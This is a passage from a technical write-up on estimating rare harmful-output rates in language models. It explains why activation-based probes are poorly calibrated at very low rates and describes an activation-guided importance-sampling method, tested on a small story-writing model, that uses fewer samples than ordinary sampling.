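Reading a rate directly from the probe would avoid the threshold, but the probe would have to be calibrated at rates far below those its training data can measure. With 50 runs per training input, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 2%, 200 times higher than 1 in 10,000. At very low rates, a small error in the curve that turns scores into probabilities causes a large relative error in the prediction. Suppose the curve is correct at 50% but 20% too steep or too shallow. An input with a true rate of 2% would get a prediction of 0.9% or 4.3%, which might pass unnoticed. An input with a true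 rate of 1 in 10,000 would get a prediction of 1 in 63,000 or 1 in 1,600.

### Using activations to guide sampling

Activations can already help with a less demanding task, deciding where to sample. Liu and colleagues start many responses from the original model and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the partial responses by the similarity of their activations and give each group about the same number of continuations. To do this, they copy partial responses from small groups and drop some from large ones. Each response has a weight, and the continuations in a group share the group's total weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased however the responses are grouped. Once there is enough text to judge, they group by a harmfulness score instead.

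They tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 runs. The best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the harmfulness score throughout took 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, and grouping at random took more than five times as many. With a poor signal, the method needed more samples, but the estimate stayed unbiased. If an evaluator instead took a probe's reading as the rate itself, a poor probe could bias the estimate.
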